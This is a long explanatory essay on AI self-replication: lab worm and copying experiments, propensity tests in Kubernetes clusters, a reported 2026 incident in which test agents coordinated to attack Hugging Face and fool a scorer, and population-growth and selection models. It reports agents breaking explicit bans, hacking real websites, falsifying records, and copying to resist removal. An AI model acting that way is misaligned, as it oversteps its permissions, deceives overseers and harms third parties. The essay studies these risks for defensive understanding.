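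The worm succeeded in 37% of its attempts but reached 62% of the machines because its copies retried failed attacks. When one copy failed against a difficult machine, another could attack it later, often in a different way. Retries also make a large difference to Palisade's chain, but in this experiment they happened without any researcher arranging them.

Several features of the set-up made it easier for the worm to spread. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none of the machines ran active defences. The researchers also gave the worm ready-made software for installing copies, so the 88% partly reflects how well they wrote that software. Before they added it, the agent often made mistakes when installing copies.

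Most of the copies were also incomplete by the Fudan group's definition. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and copies on the other machines had to send requests to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, even the copies on those five machines used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate experiment, full installation, including the model, succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. Such a network could survive the loss of many machines, but a defender who shut down every machine running the model would leave the remaining copies unable to choose their next actions.

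The experiment gave some direct evidence of adaptation. The researchers included three extra machines whose weaknesses had become public only after the model finished training. With access to published information about those weaknesses, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm also sometimes changed its own code after a failure. Since a program that rewrites itself may produce misleading logs, the researchers checked each machine directly before counting it as taken over.

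The researchers who built the worm left out any means of hiding it or making it hard to remove, withheld parts of the design from publication, and restricted access to the code.

### Results since the summer

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, brought open-weight models much closer to the best closed ones. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at about half the running cost. The strongest result in Zhou and Freeman's October study also came from GLM-5.2.

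In that study, an agent had to spread through eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and that no other open-weight model in the test completed every step. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that GLM-5.2 reached seven in the remaining trial, and that it was installing a model with 8 billion parameters rather than its own weights. As with Claude in Palisade's test, a strong model was setting up a weaker one. The installed model probably couldn't have continued alone, since models that small still fail to complete the whole process.

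Spreading through all eight machines is much harder than making one copy. Opus 4.6 had an 81% success rate in Palisade's test. If GLM-5.2 had the same chance at each machine, independently, and only one attempt at each, it would reach all eight less than a fifth of the time. But Zhou and Freeman had removed the login step that would normally protect the machines. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them describing the results as an upper bound and saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

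The same study found that copies can benefit from their predecessors' experience. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, even though nobody retrained the models between generations. Such notes could make later copies better at replicating than the original, and a test that stops after one copy would not detect this improvement.

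Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Hardware would still limit what such models could do. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a reply of a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes. Saxton instead ran a model with only 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls some of the devices in his house. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

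### How much the easy targets matter

Security specialists have made similar objections to all of these experiments. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that Palisade's agents carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Another expert, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, was harsher about Zhou and Freeman's study. In comments quoted by Nolan, he said the experiment "was engineered to succeed", pointing out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

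The easy targets are a serious limitation of these studies as tests of capability, although the orders to spread are not. Palisade acknowledges that each of its targets had a single, simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally use, and that real servers rarely have passwords where its targets did. Guan and colleagues say their results do not show whether the worm could find the few weak machines on a well-protected network, or survive there once defenders were looking for it.

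Palisade's main response is that success rose steeply across three releases each of Claude and GPT, a trend it expects open-weight models to follow. This is a good reason to doubt that setting up a working copy will remain difficult, but a weaker response to the objection about easy targets, because the targets stayed equally easy throughout and the older Claude models could already break into them. Separate hacking tests, such as AISI's, are needed to show whether agents will cope with harder targets, and agents are improving rapidly on those tests.

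Critics also doubt that an agent could move such large files unnoticed. The copies of Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, and specialists told Live Science that transfers of this size would look suspicious on a monitored company network. Watkins thinks it is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate, because it needs so much hardware. Palisade replies that companies running AI models routinely move files like these, and that each copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out in an accountant's office, which probably has no machine capable of running the model anyway. It would attract much less attention at an AI company, where suitable GPUs are common, though people there have good reason to watch them closely.

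Some outside researchers see the results as a reason to start working on defences early. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who knew of the worm research but was not directly involved, described it to Scientific American as a "wake-up call". That seems a fair response to a demonstration on unprotected machines, since the copying step already works and defenders need time to prepare.

The largest gap in the evidence may be whether a system can find servers to copy itself to. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, can be reached from the internet and are weak enough to break into, though it did not test this at scale. Guan and colleagues' worm had to search for its targets, but every machine it found on the network had a weakness.

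## Judging whether a system would do it unasked

In all the end-to-end tests described so far, researchers told the agents to copy themselves or to spread. Anyone who runs an agent on ordinary work also needs to know how likely it is to do so unasked. This propensity is harder to test than capability, because the behaviour may appear only in situations the testers didn't think to set up.

### Four ways a system could get loose

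The simplest way for such an agent to get started is for a person to launch it. In Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy organisation Encode AI predicts that models as capable as the one behind July's attack on Hugging Face will become widely available without guardrails. He expects criminals to tell them "make me money by any means necessary", in which case the model's own inclinations hardly matter.

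An agent might also copy itself to complete a task. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop tells the agent to watch inner-tube prices day and night. The agent might set up a copy on another machine in case the owner closes the laptop, even though it has no goal of surviving beyond the job.

A system that sought survival for its own sake would copy itself even after the inner tubes had arrived and the owner had cancelled the job.

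Finally, resistance to removal could spread through selection, even if the original system had no inclination to resist. If copies differ from one another, those that happen to resist removal will become more common. Selection needs an existing population, so it is more likely to sustain an outbreak than to start one.

### Why almost any goal might lead to copying

The main theoretical reason to expect unprompted copying is an argument known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which begins with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, Omohundro argued, even this robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and make copies of itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Applied to copying, it runs as follows:

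1. An agent has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve that goal.
2. The agent can do little for the goal once someone has switched it off.
3. More money and computing power would help with almost any goal.
4. A copy on another machine is both a backup and an extra worker.
5. An agent that plans well enough will therefore tend to copy itself, whatever its final goal, unless copying costs more than it gains or the goal itself rules it out.

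Whether copying itself helps an agent finish a task depends on the risks of shutdown and discovery. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being shut down before it finishes. A copy elsewhere with the same, independent risk reduces the chance of losing both to 4%, so the chance of finishing rises from 80% to 96%. But if the attempt to copy could be discovered and end the whole job, copying helps only if the risk of discovery is below about 17%. For a short task with a 1% risk of shutdown, a 1% risk of discovery is enough to make copying lower the chance of finishing. The argument that an agent would copy itself unasked is therefore strongest for agents with long tasks and little supervision.

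A common reply is that trained models need not have lasting goals. Developers train a language model to continue text and then reward it for answers and actions that score well, and neither step requires the model to keep the same goal between conversations. The same model can write a limerick for one user and check another user's accounts. Training can also teach a model to stay within its permissions without weighing the rule against a goal each time. Omohundro's argument is consistent with this, since he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

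This argument works well against the claim that every capable model has a hidden goal of surviving. It is weaker against the worry that an agent might copy itself to complete a task, because the agent would then need a goal only for as long as the task lasts, and some agents now work for days. Developers also train agents to keep trying when a task is difficult, since an agent that gives up easily is not much use.

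The argument has some experimental support. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by He and colleagues on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. These models may develop intermediate goals such as self-replication while pursuing the goals they were given. The paper also cites a demonstration by Schlatter and colleagues that language models can resist shutdown.

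### Agents in charge of an overloaded service

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran two experiments to see whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The laboratory had already published one of them in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Both papers give the same figures for each model in that experiment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

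Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops copies of a program on request. In the overload experiment, the agent had to keep its request queue and response time healthy, and to "take appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy. The instructions did not mention copying, but relieving the load required running more copies of the service. Three copies were enough, and the researchers counted any more than that as overuse. They gave each model ten trials.

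In the second experiment, the agent's "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available. The instructions warned that services might be scaled down to free resources, and an automated process then began removing copies. The researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a new deployment, separate from the shrinking one.

These are the results for some of the models, as shares of ten trials:

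| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Removal: made a copy | Removal: made too many | Removal: set up a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
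| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Shanghai AI Lab's full results for the overload experiment cover 21 configurations, with some models tested both with and without a reasoning mode. Eighteen made a copy in at least one trial. Fourteen overused at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. Zhang and colleagues' headline claim that over 50% of agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication" fits the fourteen better than the seven.

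Of the models in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest rise in overuse between the two experiments. It never made too many copies under overload, but did so in nine of ten trials when the cluster was removing its service. Zhang and colleagues read this as a response to a threat to the agent's survival. A simpler explanation is that the task had changed, because three copies were enough to solve the overload problem, but no fixed number guarantees continuous availability while something keeps deleting them. Staying online was also the agent's assigned task, so the experiment cannot distinguish a wish to survive from obedience to instructions.

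The researchers came closer to separating the two in variants of the overload experiment. In one, they told four models not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources, and the share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90% to 20%. When they kept the ban but also said that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced, the share rose to 30%. Zhang and colleagues call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but the rise from 20% to 30% is a difference of one trial out of ten.

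More worryingly, some agents broke the ban. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still copied itself in 90% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all of them, although it stayed within three copies. (According to the paper's text, the Claude models stopped completely, but its figures show that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.) The instructions were contradictory, since the agent could hardly fix the overload without using resources. Still, these agents broke the explicit rule when they could have reported the conflict.

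### Does adding copies to a cluster count?

Companies routinely use software that automatically starts more copies of a busy cloud service. The copies in these experiments ran on machines that the agent had permission to use, and the owner could list and delete them. For closed models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, the copies contained no weights because the agent reached its model through the developer's servers. These copies don't meet the experiments' own definition of self-replication, which includes copying the weights.

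The experiments show that agents will make copies without being told to when copies help with the task, and that some will make more than they need or ignore a prohibition. None of this is self-replication in the sense people fear, which requires a copy that the owner can't simply remove. Shanghai AI Lab put agents in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment but does not require developers to stop. That seems reasonable for 2025 models. The more serious evidence about current models comes from incidents that nobody designed as tests of propensity.

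### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

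Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

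METR inferred these motives from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Little of what METR found looks like a struggle to survive. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one agent was asked to accept "permadeath", and that another judged its sacrifice rational because it already had almost no prospects of its own.

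The agent that started the main message board also gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. No agent's goal needed to outlast its own run, because the next agent took up the project from the notes. This is relevant to the objection that models have no lasting goals.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. A propensity test on a single agent would miss this kind of influence, because an agent that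 would never begin an attack alone may join one that its peers have started.

The attack slowed partly by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. At least one of the remaining agents assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and decided to wait.

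When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until an internal alert on 19 July led to an investigation. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. According to its technical report, it had shut down the model family's known workloads and locked the weights by 23 July. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

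METR's account has important limits. Its investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They also could not run the research model themselves. The investigation doesn't establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that question was outside the agreed scope.

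### Other incidents of 2026

Two more disclosures came on 4 August, from AISI and OpenAI. In one of AISI's tests, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a malicious change accepted into a real open-source project, and invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world. OpenAI reported two further incidents, in one of which a model broke into a real website. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counts these as at least the fourth such disclosure in a month.

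All of these agents were taking safety or security tests, and hacking tests in particular prompt a model to hack. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises a September New York Times report on four earlier incidents, from May and June, that are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's agents had been collecting ordinary data and turned to hacking techniques when websites did not give them what they needed. The research lab Transluce identified three of the cases, and OpenAI confirmed all four. The targets included an Australian government health website and the University of New Mexico's digital library.

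In the three cases Transluce identified, the agents made only a few attempts, and Transluce found no evidence that any succeeded. The agents were apparently just trying to finish the task. Transluce saw similar activity as recently as 16 September, so the behaviour may not have ended.

There are probably many smaller cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from this count because nobody has published the number of runs in which agents behaved properly.

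### How serious a warning it was

Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's investigation, considers the July attack a major warning. Cotra compares it with the cheating that was typical six months earlier, when a single agent might alter the tests its code had to pass. The July agents worked in far larger numbers, cooperated, and pursued a project that outlasted individual runs. "Another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory," Cotra wrote, in a comment quoted by Defense One.

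Cotra's main fear is that agents will form a hidden group inside an AI company, and Cotra thinks they will probably be able to maintain one within about six months of the August report. Such a group might recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. It could skip some of the scenario's conditions, because the agents would run on the company's chips at its expense and would not need to get their weights out.

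OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but stresses that the circumstances were unusual. Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of ordinary ChatGPT.

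That is a large effect, and it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the model's surroundings. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. If the 700 attackers had come from a group of 20,000 (a rate of 3.5%), a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and it took only one agent to start the message board. The figure also comes from a hacking test, so it may not apply to agents collecting data from websites.

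The reduction also depends on someone choosing to use the safer setup. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, points out that such measures are harder to impose on everyone who uses open models. In August, Wolf added that open models were still slightly behind the best closed ones and had shown no tendency to deceive people.

OpenAI's figure is the better guide to what a ChatGPT user should expect today. Cotra's view deserves more weight when judging the next generation of models, particularly because training can strengthen these habits. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems grew more frequent during training and that some of these attempts had earned rewards.

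### Telling overreach from a drive to persist

An agent that overreaches to finish a task may do the same things as an agent that aims to keep existing, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. The two should behave differently when survival no longer helps with the task.

| Situation | Agent overreaching for its task | Agent with a drive to persist |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished or cancelled | Stops | Keeps running or copying itself |
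| Another agent will complete the task | Accepts shutdown | Still resists shutdown |
| The task is impossible, and the agent may say so and stop | Usually stops | Looks for another reason to continue |
| The agent can survive only by failing the task | Gives up its own survival | Gives up the task |

The evidence from July points towards overreach. Agents gave up their own runs to help a group trying to pass a test, which is hard to explain if each agent valued its own survival. Valuing the group's survival would explain it somewhat better, and agents often expressed loyalty to the "swarm" and the "collective" in the transcripts. But the group's projects were mostly about the scorer. When agents falsified records of their actions, the reasoning METR saw was always about deceiving the scorer, never about deceiving people.

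The Shanghai experiments do not establish whether an agent would copy itself unasked, because the threat of shutdown applied only to agents that failed. An agent with no goal beyond the task would have had the same reason to try harder. In a better experiment, researchers would tell the agent that it will be shut down whether or not it succeeds, and that a replacement will finish any remaining work. If it still made copies, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive to persist, especially if it did so across unrelated tasks. However, a model that recognised the test might behave well only while it lasted.

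The distinction matters most for prevention. A developer can reduce task-driven overreach by removing impossible tasks, limiting how long agents run, and rewarding them for reporting that they are stuck. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. These measures would help much less with a model that pursued survival as a goal in itself.

An agent with an open-ended task, such as keeping a service available or earning as much money as possible, always has a reason to keep running because the task is never finished. If it escaped its owner's control, it could behave much like a system with a drive to persist, even though no such drive had been trained into it. Anyone judging whether a system would copy itself unasked should therefore examine the tasks it will be given as closely as they examine the model itself.

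## Estimating whether a population of copies would grow

Once an agent is running outside anyone's control, the number of copies depends on how fast existing copies make new ones and how fast people shut copies down. Nobody has measured either rate for an AI agent on the open internet. A simple model can still give the exact condition for growth and show which measurements are missing.

### A model with two rates

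Let *N* be the number of running copies, *b* the copying rate and *d* the removal rate, both per existing copy per day. Then

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*)*N*

A population that starts with *N*₀ copies has *N*₀e^((*b* − *d*)*t*) copies after *t* days. It grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. Equivalently, it grows if the reproduction ratio, *b*/*d*, is above one. A copy survives for 1/*d* days on average and makes *b* new copies per day, so *b*/*d* is the average number of copies it makes before someone removes it.

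Suppose that ten copies together make one new copy a day (*b* = 0.10) and that people remove one copy in twenty each day (*d* = 0.05). The population then grows by about 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this table:

| Copying rate | Removal rate | Reproduction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | Doubles every 14 days |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.83 | Shrinks by 2% a day; 10,000 copies take 460 days to fall to one |
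| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | Shrinks by about 10% a day; 10,000 copies take 92 days to fall to one |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 | Shrinks by 1% a day; 10,000 copies take about two and a half years to fall to one |

Removing copies slightly faster than they multiply would eventually eliminate them, but the remaining copies could do a lot of harm in 460 days. The effect of a single large sweep can also be short-lived. If people removed 90% of a population growing by 5% a day and then went back to their old removal rate, the population would recover in about 46 days.

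The reproduction ratio does not measure how fast the population grows. If both rates in the first row were a hundred times higher, the ratio would still be 2, but the population would double in a little over three hours.

Chance matters a lot while there are only a few copies. With a reproduction ratio of 2, a population that starts from one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because someone may remove the first few copies before they multiply. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lineages die out is about one in a thousand. So if one outbreak dies out, that is only weak evidence that the next one will too.

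### When suitable machines run out

Exponential growth can't continue forever, because only some machines can host a copy. If there are *K* such machines, attempts to copy increasingly land on machines that already have one. A common way to model this is

d*N*/d*t* = *bN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *dN*

The population now levels off at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). With 20,000 suitable machines and the rates from the first row of the table, it levels off at 10,000. Starting from ten copies, it grows like this:

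| Day | Copies with no limit on machines | Copies with 20,000 suitable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 122 | 120 |
| 100 | 1,480 | 1,290 |
| 150 | 18,100 | 6,440 |
| 200 | 220,000 | 9,570 |
| 250 | 2.7 million | 9,960 |

The two curves are nearly the same for the first hundred days, so early growth gives almost no information about the size at which the population will stop growing.

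This version assumes that a copy can take over a machine again after the machine's owner cleans it. If owners also repair the weakness that let the copy in, each removal reduces the number of machines that copies can take over. With the same rates, the population would then peak at about 3,100 copies and die out, though about 16,000 of the 20,000 machines would have hosted a copy at some point.

### How fast the Morris and Slammer worms spread

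The Morris worm began spreading on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm*. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US government's audit office (GAO), reports that the first sightings came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time and that the worm had infected thousands of computers by early morning. If it had infected 2,000 by 6 a.m., the number of infected computers doubled about every 50 minutes on average.

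The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers, but this isn't based on a count. GAO traced the figure to press accounts that had reportedly applied an estimated 10% infection rate at MIT to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000. University experts did most of the work of removing the worm, and it was gone from most sites within two days. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them at first but made it harder to send them the fixes.

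There are much better measurements for Slammer, which started spreading on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. At that pace, one copy would have become 75,000 in about two minutes twenty seconds. It actually took up to ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks they were spreading through.

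Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. This reduced the load on networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, so the size of the outbreak depended mainly on how many owners had not installed it.

Slammer was unusually fast. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took about 37 minutes to double its number of infected machines, but it infected more machines than Slammer did, over 359,000 in a day. Its growth followed the same kind of flattening curve as the 20,000-machine example.

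### What carries over to AI agents

Like these worms, an AI agent that spread by breaking into computers would probably grow more slowly as it ran out of machines, and most of its growth might happen before anyone organised a response. Other features of the old worms apply less well to AI agents.

The most obvious difference from earlier worms is speed. Slammer fitted into a single packet, whereas a model with 9 billion parameters takes 24 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's experiment would take more than two and a half hours. A population of agents that carry their weights therefore can't double in seconds, but it might not grow much more slowly than Code Red did. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy, and if every copy made another each hour, the population would double hourly.

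A capable model also needs scarce chips. Researchers have no good estimate of how many machines have such chips, can be reached from the internet and are badly secured, so *K* is unknown. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice the lost processing power, which raises the removal rate. A copy on a rented machine has to pay rent.

An agent that can change its approach has an advantage, because when owners repair one weakness it can look for another, and finding one adds machines to the pool. In *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, expects the first self-reproducing machines to be viruses of this kind. He thinks they will come before machines that can maintain themselves, because a virus can use hardware that people built. This is speculation, but it fits the order in which the scenario's conditions seem to be getting easier to meet.

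Palisade gives ten days as the time a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. If owners removed each copy after ten days on average, *d* would be 0.1, and the population would grow if each copy made more than one other in that time. Setting up a copy takes an hour or less, so an agent could spend nearly all of the ten days looking for a machine. Growth would then depend mostly on how long the search took, which laboratory tests have measured less than any other step. Detection would probably get faster once defenders knew what to look for.

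### Selection without any intention

The model treats all copies as identical. If they differ in heritable traits that affect survival, the average removal rate can change even though no individual copy changes.

Suppose people remove 12% of a population of 10,000 copies each day, while the copies reproduce at 10% a day. One hundred of the copies run on machines whose owners seldom check them, and their descendants seek out similar machines. People remove only 8% of these each day. The total falls at first, reaching about 2,000 after 115 days, when the two kinds are equally common. Then it rises, and by day 230 there are about 10,000 copies again, nearly all of the kind that is hard to remove. This can happen even if none of the copies has a goal of surviving. People trying to wipe out the population would see nearly four months of progress before the trend reversed.

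Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI in general, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Individuals vary.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions don't require genes, or even reproduction in the ordinary sense. Companies that imitate a successful product can satisfy the second one. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, calls an AI system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, regardless of its intentions. A lion that kills its rivals' cubs is selfish in this sense, because lions that do so leave more offspring.

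Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. For example, an agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". A company using the less scrupulous agent may outcompete its rivals, who then copy it. Similarly, a system is more likely to stay in use and shape later systems if switching it off would disrupt daily operations.

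### How much of the selecting people do

The main objection is that people decide which AI systems get made and used. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that selection produces selfishness fairly reliably when it is blind, and that Hendrycks starts from the broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

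They also doubt that AI systems evolve the way organisms do. Developers borrow ideas from one another and often redesign a system from scratch, so there are no clear lines of descent along which small changes could accumulate. But they do not think domestication guarantees safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition will inevitably make commercial AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about the traits people select by accident. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems face selection for usefulness, which makes them submissive and flattering rather than domineering. Hendrycks also expects flattery, because users can reward a system for seeming useful when it isn't. Training can reward worse habits too, as when the OpenAI training run rewarded some attempts to probe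 the surrounding systems. A badly designed reward is enough to explain such cases without an argument about natural selection.

The two sides largely agree about copies outside anyone's control. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems could "go feral", as domestic animals do when they start breeding without human control, and that competition among such systems would be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry considers selection a better-founded reason to worry than instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

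The remaining dispute is about how close that situation is. In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. According to the abstract on The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how near the dangerous kind of evolution is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that uncertainty about serious or irreversible harm is no reason to delay cost-effective precautions. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precautions can do more harm than they prevent, and he considers today's AI systems fully domesticated. But he supports the trio's proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

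There is not yet an agreed way to tell when a system has moved from one situation to the other. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for regulators to assess this using measurable thresholds for both the model and the whole system around it.

How much selection could achieve depends on the number of generations. Hendrycks suggests that AI generations might eventually take minutes. Boudry thinks evolution in the wild could produce a drive for self-preservation after millions of rounds of selection. In the invented population with *b* = 0.10, a generation takes ten days on average, so a million generations would take about 27,000 years. A population that spreads this slowly is therefore unlikely to develop a complex new drive through blind evolution. Selection among variants that already exist is much faster, as the example with the 100 hard-to-remove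 copies shows.

Selection still needs heritable variation, which exact copies of the weights don't provide. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack it too. Agents could supply it by editing their own instructions or by leaving notes for their successors, as in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. When agents make these changes deliberately, the process is no longer blind, but improvements can accumulate much faster than through random errors.

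### Copying a persona instead of a model

Instructions are also much easier to copy than weights. OpenClaw, an open-source harness formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, became popular in late January 2026. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents, it connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging services. An agent's character comes from a few text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values, and the model reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*.

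*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, warns that agents could spread by copying only these files, which total about 50 kilobytes. Even with its history and to-do lists, an agent might need only a megabyte, about a millionth of the size of a 500-billion-parameter model's weights. A slow home connection could upload a megabyte in about a second. The essay credits AISI's RepliBench with describing the same threat earlier.

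In the essay's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it rents a server with her account, copies its personality files there and starts a second agent. The danger begins when nobody is watching the copies or when nobody can shut them down. The copies could then vary easily, since any edit to their files is a mutation. Agents could also combine parts of each other's files, so there would be no sharp boundaries between species.

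The essay compares the likely harm, such as scams, spam and stolen computing power, to that of computer viruses, and does not consider these agents a likely existential risk. That seems right for agents with the abilities of early 2026, but the harm would grow as the models they use improve.

### What happened on Moltbook

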